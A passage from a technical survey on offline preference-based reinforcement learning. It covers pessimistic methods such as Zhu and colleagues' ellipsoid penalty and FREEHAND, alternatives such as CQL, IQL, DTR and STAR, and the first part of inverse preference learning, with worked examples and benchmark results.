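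A comparison provides information only about the difference x between the two actions' features. The matrix Σ, the average of xxᵀ over all n comparisons, measures how much the data compare each direction in feature space. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂:

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, with f = c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

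Here c is a constant, B limits the size of θ, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The number γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps, so it is the reciprocal of the factor κ from the previous section. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions with more comparisons.

The pessimistic value of a policy π is its lowest value over this ellipsoid. If φ_π is the average feature vector of the actions that π takes, this lowest value is

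Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖

The first term is the ordinary estimate, measured relative to a fixed reference vector v. The second is a penalty that grows as the data cover the policy's features less well.

For the three grips, give A and C one feature each and use B as the reference. With λ = 0, the penalty is f for A, about 31.6f for C and zero for B. The choice then depends on f, as the table shows. (The formula ignores the lower limit of −5 on C's reward.)

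| f | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.84 | C |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | −4.49 | A |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0 | −26.6 | B |

A penalty that is too small doesn't correct the greedy mistake, and one that is too large makes the learner fall back on the reference. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theoretical formula gives an f of about 11, which would make the learner choose B. The value is this large mostly because γ is calculated as if the sigmoid were at its flattest everywhere. The theory is therefore more useful for showing how the loss shrinks with more data than for choosing the penalty in practice.

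Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most proportional to f times the norm in the penalty, calculated for the best policy. That norm is a form of concentrability. They also prove that this bound is close to the best possible, since no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times Λ√(d/n) over all problems in which the norm is at most Λ.

### A bandit where more data do not help

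The same paper gives a counterexample to greedy learning in a four-action bandit, a problem with one state and one step. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the dataset's n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂. These actions differ only in the second feature, so the labels give an accurate estimate of the second weight. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about the first weight.

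a₂ is one point worse than a₃ but wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the estimated first weight is usually positive, which makes a₁ look better than a₄ and a₂ look better than a₃. The greedy policy then chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that its expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but the greedy policy also failed to improve in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons. They link this failure to reward over-optimisation in language models.

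The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant factor. The penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays roughly the same as n grows, because the data never include a second comparison involving the first feature. The penalty on a₄ falls as 1/√n. While that penalty exceeds 0.1, the learner may choose a₃ instead, for a loss of only 0.1.

No comparison in the dataset involves a₄, but the data still cover it because a₄ differs from a₃ in exactly the way that a₁ differs from a₂. Coverage here depends on features, so a good action can be absent from the labels and still have a small penalty. This works only if the features are right. If the three features omitted some property of a₄, the small penalty would give false confidence.

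### Why the method needs a reference

The reference vector v deals with the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference between these features is (0, 1), so no number of labels can provide information about the first weight.

Without a reference, the penalty for the first action includes this unknown weight. Its norm is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0. The guarantee becomes useless, even though the labels cover the only difference that matters to the choice. If the reference v is the second action's vector, (1, 0), the first action becomes (0, 1) and the norm is at most 1. Subtracting v shifts every estimate by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend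 the most common feature vector in the data for v.

The paper extends the method to comparisons of whole trajectories by adding up the features of all steps, assuming the learner knows how the environment behaves. Neural networks are harder to handle because their features change during training. The paper's error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that remains even with infinitely many labels. For networks, the paper suggests approximations such as conservative Q-learning or a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

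### FREEHAND

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues remove the assumption of linear rewards in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any class of reward functions that contains the true one, and these functions can score a whole trajectory at once. In the basic version the learner knows the environment's dynamics.

FREEHAND finds the reward function r̂ with the highest likelihood, then keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of that of r̂. For the three grips, a margin of 3 keeps rewards as low as about 0.68 for A and about −2.96 for C. It also keeps rewards as high as 5 for C, so the set reflects the lopsided evidence, which a symmetric ellipsoid would not.

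Finally, FREEHAND evaluates each policy with the remaining reward function that is least favourable to it, and returns the policy with the best result:

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r of [ J(π; r) − J(μ; r) ]

J(π; r) is the expected return of π under the reward r, and μ is a reference distribution of trajectories. Subtracting J(μ; r) serves the same purpose as the vector v. Without this subtraction, the least favourable reward function might give every trajectory a low score.

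Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded data as the reference, which also protects against learning a policy worse than the recorded behaviour. The recorded behaviour then scores exactly 0 under every reward function, so the policy that FREEHAND chooses must score at least 0 under the reward function least favourable to it. If the true reward function is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour.

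The main theorem covers any target policy, whether or not it is the best one. With N labels, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √(c · log(M/δ) / N)

where M measures the size of the class of reward functions. The coefficient C_r is a concentrability coefficient for preferences. To calculate it, take a wrong reward function and find its error in the difference between the target's return and the reference's. Divide this by its root-mean-square error on recorded pairs, and take the largest ratio over the whole class. A large C_r means that some reward function fits the recorded pairs well but badly misjudges the target. Doubling C_r quadruples the number of labels needed for the same guarantee.

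A second version of the algorithm also learns the dynamics. It keeps a set of plausible environment models and evaluates each policy under the worst combination of reward and model. Even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, the models only have to predict one step at a time.

### Why FREEHAND is hard to run

Zhan and colleagues describe the last step of FREEHAND as computationally hard in general. Each policy has its own least favourable reward function, so evaluating even one policy requires a search through all the reward functions that fit the labels well. If the reward functions are neural networks, no general method can do this search exactly.

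The number of policies is also a problem. When a reward depends on the whole trajectory, the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. With two possible states at each of ten steps, there are 2,046 possible histories of states. A policy needs an action for each history, so with two actions there are 2^2046 deterministic policies. Bellman backups normally avoid searching through every policy by choosing the best action one state at a time. FREEHAND cannot use these backups directly, because changing the action in one state can change which reward function is least favourable everywhere else.

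The paper's workaround replaces the strict limit on the likelihood with a weighted term. Two networks take turns updating. One lowers the policy's return relative to the reference while still fitting the labels, and the other adjusts the policy to raise that return. A higher weight on fitting the labels makes the learner less pessimistic. The paper suggests this procedure without testing it. The procedure also needs fresh trajectories from each new policy, which an offline learner can get only from a simulator. Two later algorithms, APPO and PVO, instead train value functions on pairs of segments.

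### Covering steps and covering trajectories

Standard offline theory measures coverage one step at a time. For each step, state and action, the probability that the target policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step is divided by the probability of the same state and action at that step in the data. Per-step concentrability is the largest of these ratios. Per-trajectory concentrability is the largest such ratio for complete trajectories.

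In the earlier system with one state and two actions, the behaviour policy picks each action half the time and the target always picks the first. The per-step ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. Over ten steps the per-trajectory ratio is 2^10, or 1,024. Among 1,024 recorded runs, about 512 contain the target's action at any given step, but on average only one matches the target at all ten steps.

How much this gap matters for preferences depends on which reward functions are allowed. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, C_r² in this example is about 512, because a reward function can be wrong only about the target's trajectory and still fit nearly all the labels. If the reward is a sum of ten separate step rewards, C_r² is only 5, because the recorded runs mix the two actions independently at every step and an error in any step's reward therefore affects many comparisons. Assuming that rewards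 are additive thus reduces the number of labels the guarantee requires by a factor of about 100.

For unrestricted trajectory rewards, no algorithm can avoid depending on the larger, per-trajectory ratio. Zhan and colleagues prove that when this ratio is C and N is large, the worst-case loss of any method is at least on the order of √((C − 1)/N). FREEHAND comes close to this limit. When the ratio is infinite, as with the cup logs in which no run goes from the table to the rack, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, as Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. One such assumption is that rewards are additive, but it is not always enough.

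### When comparisons cannot show how to join two runs

Zhan and colleagues prove this with a simple example, adapted here to the robot arm. The arm carries a cup and then sets it down, and it can do each step gently or quickly. In half the recorded runs, it carries the cup gently and sets it down quickly, and in the other half it does the reverse. Each action appears in half the data at each step, so the per-step ratio for any policy is at most 2.

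The labels could come from a person who gives 1 point for each gentle step and 0 for each quick one, or from a person who does the reverse. Every recorded run totals 1 under both reward functions, so all comparisons are even, and no number of labels can show which person is giving them.

The best policy for the first person is gentle at both steps, and it earns 2 from that person and 0 from the second. For any policy, the two returns add up to 2, so the two losses also add up to 2. Every algorithm therefore loses at least 1 with one of the two people.

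Numerical rewards for each step would remove the problem. One run of each kind would show which action earns the point, and a value-based method could combine the gentle carry from one run with the gentle finish from the other. Trajectory comparisons can therefore be harder to learn from than step rewards, even when both datasets contain the same behaviour and the total reward is the sum of the step rewards.

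This matters for suboptimal data because joining the good parts of poor runs is the main way to improve on those runs. The data must cover the required steps and include comparisons that separate the good parts from the bad ones. In the example, a few runs that are gentle throughout would break the tie. So would comparing short segments that show only the carry, if people can judge the carry on its own.

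Pessimism does not recover the missing information. Relative to the recorded runs, an all-gentle policy scores 1 with one person and −1 with the other, so FREEHAND's objective does not favour that policy. FREEHAND may instead reproduce the recorded behaviour, which earns 1 from either person. A greedy learner that guesses will earn 2 or 0. If both people are equally likely, both approaches average 1, so pessimism removes the risk without raising the average.

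### Learning without explicit pessimism

Whether removing that risk is worthwhile depends on the aim. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising the worst-case return is not the only cautious choice. Suppose one action is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.8. The first has the higher lower bound, but either could be 0.4 worse than the other. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected shortfall relative to the better action to 0.2.

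*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against pessimism. Its Bayesian agent maximises the average return over all the environments that could have produced the data. The main illustration is a two-armed bandit. The data cover only arm 0, which gives a reward half the time, and the agent then gets 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent always pulls arm 0. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 for a while and then keeps whichever arm does better.

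Suppose the agent needs ten pulls to decide. It earns about 46 instead of 50 if arm 1 pays out 10% of the time, and about 90 if arm 1 pays out 90% of the time. This argument is strongest for poor datasets, where the best actions are often the rare ones that pessimism penalises most.

For larger problems, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, an algorithm that trains several models of the environment and a policy with memory, which can infer during use which model fits best. Without pessimism, overestimated values become a serious problem, and NEUBAY limits them by running long simulations. After H simulated steps, the learning target includes the estimated value of the final state multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps, 3.7 after 100 and less than 0.1 after 500. Model errors grow with the length of the simulation, so NEUBAY stops a simulation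 where the models disagree too much, but it does not reduce the reward because of this uncertainty.

On 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, the algorithm performed about as well as leading conservative methods and set new best results on seven of them. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that had moderate coverage. Versions with short simulations failed because they severely overestimated values.

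These results rest on assumptions that are difficult to meet with preference data. NEUBAY learns from numerical rewards, and its policy also receives rewards during use. A policy trained on comparisons can observe how the environment responds to a new action, but it gets new evidence about what people want only if someone supplies more labels. Long simulations also do not remove errors in a learned reward. If the reward model overestimates by 0.1 at every step, the error adds about 9.9 to the target over 500 simulated steps with γ = 0.99.

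The Bayesian approach also depends on the prior, the beliefs about rewards before any labels arrive. If C's reward is equally likely under the prior to be anywhere between −5 and 5, its average after one win is 2.19, and the agent picks C over A. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average is only 0.41, and the agent picks A. A sensible prior can therefore have much of the effect of a penalty, but one comparison provides very little evidence about whether the prior is sensible.

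Better coverage can also make pessimism unnecessary. Zhan and colleagues give a greedy algorithm for comparisons in which a person sees one state and two actions and judges which action has the higher long-term value under the best policy. Its guarantee requires that the data cover the states the best policy visits, that every action in those states appear in comparisons, and that near-ties between the best action and the others be rare. No action then has just a single lucky win, as C did. If there is a fixed gap between the best action and the rest, the number of labels needed for a loss of at most ε grows as 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as for FREEHAND. But like the regret model, the method assumes that people can recognise good actions.

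Another option is to subtract from the objective β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for such penalties. In a one-step problem, the best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the action's learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If r always lies between 0 and R, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy the objective could select, even when the learned reward is wrong.

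This replaces pessimism with the assumptions that the reference policy produced the data and that β is large enough relative to the rewards. For R = 1, the factor is at most 7.4 with β = 0.5, but about 22,000 with β = 0.1. If the reference policy chooses each of the three grips as often as it appears in the comparisons, C has a probability of 1 in 2,002. With the greedy estimates of 0.85, 0 and 5, the new policy then picks C 4% of the time when β = 1 and 77% of the time when β = 0.5.

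## Conservative value learning with a learned reward

FREEHAND's search through all plausible reward functions is impractical for neural networks, so most systems use the simpler two-stage method from the earlier experiments. They score every recorded step with one fitted reward model, then run a standard offline algorithm that treats the scores as true rewards.

Because the stages are separate, researchers can combine any reward model with any offline algorithm. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives theoretical support for this separation. Its pessimistic actor–critic algorithm was designed for numerical scores of whole trajectories, and adapting it to preferences only requires fitting the reward with logistic regression instead of squared-error regression.

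### Two sources of error

A policy trained this way can fail because the reward model scored a step wrongly or because the value function is wrong about an action missing from the dataset. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with a separate term for each error. The bound applies to a pessimistic version of the method in environments with a linear structure. The reward term shrinks as 1/√N for N labelled trajectories, while the value term shrinks as the total number of recorded steps, labelled or not, grows. Adding unlabelled steps can therefore improve the value estimates without making the reward more accurate.

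Backups spread reward errors to earlier steps. Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 1.5 instead of 1 when a robot arm lifts a cup from the tray to the rack. With γ = 0.9, the value of moving the cup from the table to the tray rises from 0.9 to 1.35, and the value of the step before that rises from 0.81 to about 1.22. Every route that ends with this lift is therefore overvalued by 50%.

Reward errors that average zero can also accumulate, because a backup uses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose every state has four recorded actions of equal true value, and the reward errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest estimate is then overrated by about 0.103 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up over all future steps to 0.103 / (1 − 0.9), or 1.03, which is more than the cup task's only reward. All these actions are in the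 data, so a method that guards only against unseen actions does not prevent this error.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the value error by changing the loss for Q. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

α · [ average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over recorded actions ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

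The last term is the ordinary Bellman error on recorded steps. The term in brackets, weighted by α, lowers Q for actions the policy favours and raises it for actions in the data.

If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the effect can be calculated exactly. Write π for the policy's probability of an action and π_β for the action's share of the data in that state. The part of the loss that involves this action's Q is

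α · (π − π_β) · Q + ½ · π_β · (Q − target)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = target − α · (π/π_β − 1)

Suppose the policy chooses a fast swing 90% of the time and a slow lift 10% of the time, but the swing makes up only 5% of the data and the lift 95%. With α = 0.1, the update subtracts 0.1 × (0.9/0.05 − 1) = 1.7 from the swing's target value and adds 0.09 to the lift's. If the targets are 2 for the swing and 1 for the lift, the new values are 0.3 and 1.09, so the lift becomes the better choice. The penalty on the swing shrinks as the policy moves towards the lift.

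CQL can therefore overestimate individual actions that are common in the data. But the average adjustment over the policy's actions is never positive, and here it is −1.52. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value with high probability. This guarantee assumes the dataset's rewards are correct apart from sampling noise. If a reward model overrates a step, the estimate can still exceed the policy's value under the rewards people intend.

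The formula also requires every action to appear in the data. For an action with no data, the squared term disappears and its table entry can fall without limit. The practical version of CQL replaces the average over the policy's actions with the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. This is a smooth version of the maximum, so it pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest Q, and the push weakens as their values fall.

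### When the penalty is too strong or the data are nearly random

Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises the return estimated from the data, minus a penalty, weighted by α, for differing from the behaviour policy. A large α therefore makes the learned policy imitate the data, even when the data are bad.

In a one-step problem where 95% of the recorded actions are worth 0 and 5% are worth 1, the best policy under this objective always picks the good action if α is 0.025 or less. It picks the good action 29% of the time with α = 0.1 and only 7% with α = 1, barely better than the 5% it would get by copying the data.

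The right penalty weight α depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the chosen policy as multiplying α by ten. The scale of learned rewards can depend on when the reward model stopped training, so an α that works for true rewards may be far too large or too small for learned ones.

Nearly random data cause a different problem. If the data contain ten actions equally often, a policy that always picks the same action has a penalty of 9α, whichever action it picks. The choice of action then depends on the value estimates, which the penalty does not protect from error.

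On random data from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, CQL scored 35.4, 10.8 and 7.0, close to the results of soft actor-critic without offline safeguards. On mixtures of random and expert data, it scored 92.5, 110.5 and 91.1, while behavioural cloning scored no more than 10.1 on any task. CQL's advantage is therefore largest when suboptimal data contain some good behaviour for the penalty to favour.

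### Implicit Q-learning

CQL still evaluates unseen actions to push their values down. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), avoids evaluating them. It uses only actions from the dataset to estimate the value of the best ones in each state.

It does this with an expectile, a version of the average that gives more weight to high values. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a set of numbers x is the m that minimises the average of

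|τ − 1(x < m)| · (x − m)²

where 1(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. Numbers above m thus have a weight of τ, and numbers below it have a weight of 1 − τ.

Take four recorded actions with values 0, 0, 0 and 10. At the minimum, the weighted pulls from above and below are equal, so

τ · (10 − m) = (1 − τ) · 3m

The expectile is 2.5 (the average) for τ = 0.5, 7.5 for τ = 0.9, and about 9.7 for τ = 0.99. It approaches the largest value in the data as τ approaches 1.

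IQL trains two networks in alternation. It fits V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions, then fits Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. The separate V network keeps IQL from overvaluing an action that sometimes leads to a good state by chance. Suppose the four values came from four attempts at one action, which leads to a good state a quarter of the time. The action is worth 2.5 on average, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 7.5. IQL averages over outcomes when it fits Q and uses the expectile only to compare actions.

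Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate why repeated backups help, using a small U-shaped maze and a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. When they estimated the value of the recorded behaviour and improved on it only once, the estimates faded too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL, which backs up values repeatedly, came close to the optimal values with τ = 0.95.

IQL trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), so actions that are better than the state's estimated value count for more. With β = 0, this is behavioural cloning. For the four actions above, β = 0.1 gives the best action a probability of 48%, and β = 0.5 gives it 98%. Training the policy does not affect the value function, so a poor policy cannot introduce new errors into the backups.

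On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, IQL averaged 76.9 and CQL 77.6. On six AntMaze datasets, where the policy has to join parts of different trajectories, IQL averaged 63.0 and CQL 50.6. Copying only the best 10% of trajectories averaged 74.0 on locomotion but 22.4 on AntMaze. IQL took about 20 minutes to train, compared with 80 for CQL.

### Why IQL became the standard baseline

Kim and colleagues used IQL to train policies on every reward model they compared, and many later papers did the same. *PrefMMT* (2024), which tests another transformer-based preference model, explains that a fixed offline setup makes the comparison fair and keeps the focus on the preference model.

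IQL also loses less performance with learned rewards than some alternatives. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 paid crowdworkers and ran the two-stage recipe with three offline algorithms. Replacing the true rewards with those from a simple reward network lowered the average score on nine locomotion datasets from 81.6 to 73.3 for IQL, from 78.3 to 50.1 for CQL, and from about 76 to 52 for TD3+BC, which adds a behavior-cloning term to an actor–critic method.

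CQL's worst result was on Hopper's medium-replay data, where its score dropped from 95.1 to 1.8. Noise in the human labels is unlikely to be the main cause, because CQL scored 2.1 with labels from a script. A mismatch between the penalty and the scale of the learned reward may explain the drop, but the experiment did not test this. Individual results also varied a lot. With a transformer reward model on the same dataset, CQL scored 53.0 and IQL scored 22.7.

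IQL is also sensitive to reward scale, because doubling all rewards has the same effect on its copying weights as doubling β. For the locomotion tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues divide rewards by the difference between the best and worst returns in the dataset. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that IQL's total score fell by 17.2% without reward normalisation and by 16.2% with a high expectile. On AntMaze, Kostrikov and colleagues also subtract 1 from every reward, which penalises each step before the goal. With learned rewards, designers have to choose both the scale and the constant without knowing the true values.

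A good score with IQL is also weak evidence that the reward model is accurate, since Shin and colleagues found that trivial rewards can produce good policies on many benchmarks.

### Wrong rewards on familiar actions

Neither CQL nor IQL checks whether the learned reward is correct. If the policy chooses an action exactly as often as it appears in the data, CQL subtracts nothing from the action's value, however wrong its reward is. IQL can make such an error worse. If four recorded actions are all worth 0 but the reward model scores one of them 10, the 0.9-expectile of their values is 7.5 instead of 0.

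Tu and colleagues give an example in which a wrong reward leads to a bad combination of trajectories. A robot starts in state 1 or 2, passes through state 3 or 4, and ends in state 5 or 6. The data contain four runs: 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. The step rewards are:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
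| 4 to 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

The best route from state 1 is 1–3–5, with a true total of 4. The robot can also join two runs from the data into 1–4–5, which has a true total of 3 but a learned total of 4.5. An algorithm that maximises the learned reward picks this worse route. The learned rewards rank all four labelled pairs correctly, so the error cannot be detected from the labels.

Every step of the joined route is in the data, but CQL still penalises it more than the recorded route because only one of the three recorded visits to state 4 continues to state 5. Without discounting, the penalties are 3α for the joined route and α for the recorded one, so CQL correctly picks the recorded route if α is above 0.25. More data on the overrated step would make the mistake harder to avoid. If 98 of 100 visits to state 4 continued to state 5, α would have to exceed 24.

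IQL gives a similar result. With τ = 0.7, it estimates the value of the step from 1 to 4 as 3.8 and chooses the correct route. With τ = 0.9, the estimate rises to 4.2 and it chooses the wrong one. The cautious settings do not detect the reward error, so they would also reject the joined route if its true total were 4.5, and would miss the improvement that offline learning is meant to find.

Lowering the discount factor, as Yang and colleagues do, can limit the damage by reducing how far uncertain values spread. Other methods change how the policy uses the learned reward or how the reward model fits the labels, or they do without a reward model.

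### Regularising with the returns of recorded trajectories

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, combines value learning with a Decision Transformer. This network learns to predict each recorded action from recent states, actions and the total reward the run went on to earn. Given a high target return, it then produces the actions that went with such returns in the data. In the example, the recorded runs from state 1 have total learned rewards of 4 and 3, so a high target leads to the correct route, 1–3–5. However, a Decision Transformer has little ability to join runs, even when joining them would help.

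DTR therefore trains the transformer with the loss

L = copying loss − λ · (sum of Q over the predicted actions)

The weight λ starts near zero and grows steadily during training, so the policy learns to reproduce good recorded runs before the value function pushes it towards new combinations. Each target for Q is the sum of the learned rewards over a recorded stretch plus the lower of two value estimates for what follows.

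DTR also normalises the outputs of several reward models and then averages them. Tu and colleagues found that a single model gave different states very similar rewards, a weak signal for learning. Normalising the average directly made the differences larger but also magnified the errors.

At deployment, the policy receives no rewards, so DTR cannot calculate how much of the target return remains. Instead, it lowers the target by a fixed amount at each step. It tries five initial targets, from half to twice the best return in the dataset, and takes the proposed action with the highest Q-value.

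All the tests were offline and used the crowdsourced *Uni-RLHF* comparisons. Average scores on the nine locomotion datasets were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with learned rewards | 67.5 |
| IQL with learned rewards | 73.3 |
| Flow to Better, which generates improved trajectories | 77.4 |
| Q-regularised transformer with learned rewards | 78.3 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

The plain Decision Transformer did worse than IQL, so avoiding value learning altogether did more harm than good. The Q-regularised transformer, an earlier design that Tu and colleagues adapted to preferences, also achieved most of DTR's advantage over IQL. DTR scored 79.6 with a constant λ and 80.3 without its reward normalisation. On six datasets from a simulated robot hand, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL 38.1.

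The theoretical bound does not cover DTR as tested, because the bound assumes that the algorithm evaluates policies under the least favourable plausible reward. FREEHAND does this, but DTR uses the average of its reward models.

### Limiting the reward gap

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, change how the reward model is fitted. To keep error-free labels from widening the gap between two segments' totals without limit, STAR treats each label as slightly uncertain, replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε. For a pair with one label, the loss is then lowest at a finite gap of

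log((1 − ε) / ε)

With ε = 0.1 the gap is 2.2, and with ε = 0.01 it is 4.6.

This limits extreme rewards but does not account for the amount of evidence behind them. In the earlier example of the three grips, setting ε = 0.1 lowers the reward of C, which won its only comparison, from 5 to 2.2, and the reward of the well-tested A from 0.85 to 0.66. C keeps the highest reward for every ε below 0.5, so a greedy policy still chooses it.

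STAR deals with value errors separately, by training an additional Q function. Its backups use only recorded actions and combine their values with a soft maximum, which gives 8.6 for action values of 0, 0, 0 and 10 at a temperature of 1. The resulting values define a reference policy, and a KL penalty keeps the learned policy near it. Bai and colleagues prove that in a finite problem these values never exceed the ordinary optimal values. Both sets of values use the same reward, so both can still be too high if that reward is wrong.

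The experiments that isolate STAR's two components were online, where the agent collected new data during training and a script labelled its behaviour. Across six locomotion and robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 94% of the score of soft actor-critic with true rewards, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. On a running task, it overestimated values by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods. On a window-opening task, the success rate was 65% with both components, 50% without the limit on the reward gap, 41% without the policy penalty and 10% without either.

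The offline tests used human comparisons on eight D4RL datasets and four from Robosuite, a set of robot-arm tasks:

| Tasks | DTR | STAR | IQL with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 55.9 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 88.7 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | 74.3 | 77.0 | 78.6 |

Bai and colleagues report a 29.7% offline improvement over leading methods on D4RL, but STAR's average is only about 4% above DTR's. On AntMaze, STAR's scores have standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, much larger than its lead. On Robosuite, STAR scored below inverse preference learning (79.3), which trains a value function directly on comparisons. These offline results are promising, but they don't establish that the reductions in overestimation seen online also occur with a fixed dataset.

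### Binary reward labelling

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives every step of the preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected clip a reward of −1, then runs a standard offline algorithm on the labelled clips without learning a reward model.

These rewards are crude, but they fit the comparisons as well as possible if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears twice. Each clip's rewards can then be chosen independently, and the loss is lowest when the winning clip's total exceeds the losing clip's by as much as possible, which is 40 for 20-step clips. If a state-action pair appears in several clips, the offline algorithm in effect uses the average of its labels. For example, a state-action pair that appears in three winning clips and one losing clip has a reward of 0.5.

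Like STAR's limit on the gap, this method does not distinguish strong from weak evidence, so any caution has to come from the offline algorithm. Grip C would have a reward of 1 after its single win, while grip A would have 0.4 after a thousand comparisons.

The main experiment was offline and used labels that a script drew from the Bradley–Terry model. Across nine locomotion datasets, binary labels had an average score of 65.2, compared with 56.2 for a standard reward model and 85.0 for true rewards. Inverse preference learning averaged 39.0, even though it could also use the full unlabelled dataset. However, both the reward model and inverse preference learning beat binary labels on the medium data from Hopper and Walker2d.

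In this experiment, the offline algorithm learned only from the clips that had been compared. More commonly, only a few clips in a large dataset are labelled, and binary labelling cannot score the rest without an additional model.

The quality of the data also mattered. On the three medium-expert datasets, policies trained on binary labels scored 92, 98 and 110, close to or above the results with true rewards. On medium-replay data from Hopper and Walker2d, they scored 28.5 and 34.9, compared with 94.1 and 75.4 with true rewards. This is probably because most comparisons between the two halves of medium-expert data favour the expert, so the labels separate good behaviour from mediocre behaviour, whereas medium-replay data contain many levels of skill, so a mediocre clip can be labelled +1 or −1 depending on which clip it was compared with.

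## Training value functions on pairs of segments

A preference label applies to a whole segment, but methods that use reward models or binary labels convert it into a number for every step. A standard offline algorithm then fits its value function to each step's number, including the reward model's guesses about how to divide credit within a segment. Inverse preference learning, APPO and PVO instead train the value function on pairs of segments, which are what people compare.

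### The reward implied by a value function

All three methods use the Bellman equation in reverse. The equation normally turns a reward function into a value function. Rearranging it gives the reward function that a value function implies, called the induced reward:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. That value depends on how the robot acts afterward, so the induced reward has two definitions. For a fixed policy, V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's actions. For the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q, V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′, a′).

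In the cup example, lifting the cup from the tray to the rack has a Q of 1, the careless swing has a Q of 0, and carrying the cup from the table to the tray has a Q of 0.9. Under the greedy policy, the tray has a value of 1, so the induced reward for carrying is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is correct. Under a policy that lifts or swings with equal probability, the tray has a value of 0.5, and the same Q implies a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for carrying.

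*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) proves that, for a fixed policy, value functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one. An algorithm can therefore test a value function against preference labels without first learning a reward function.

### Inverse preference learning

Inverse preference learning (IPL) puts the induced reward into the Bradley–Terry model, where other methods put the output of a reward network:

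P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ over A of [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − Σ over B of [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] )

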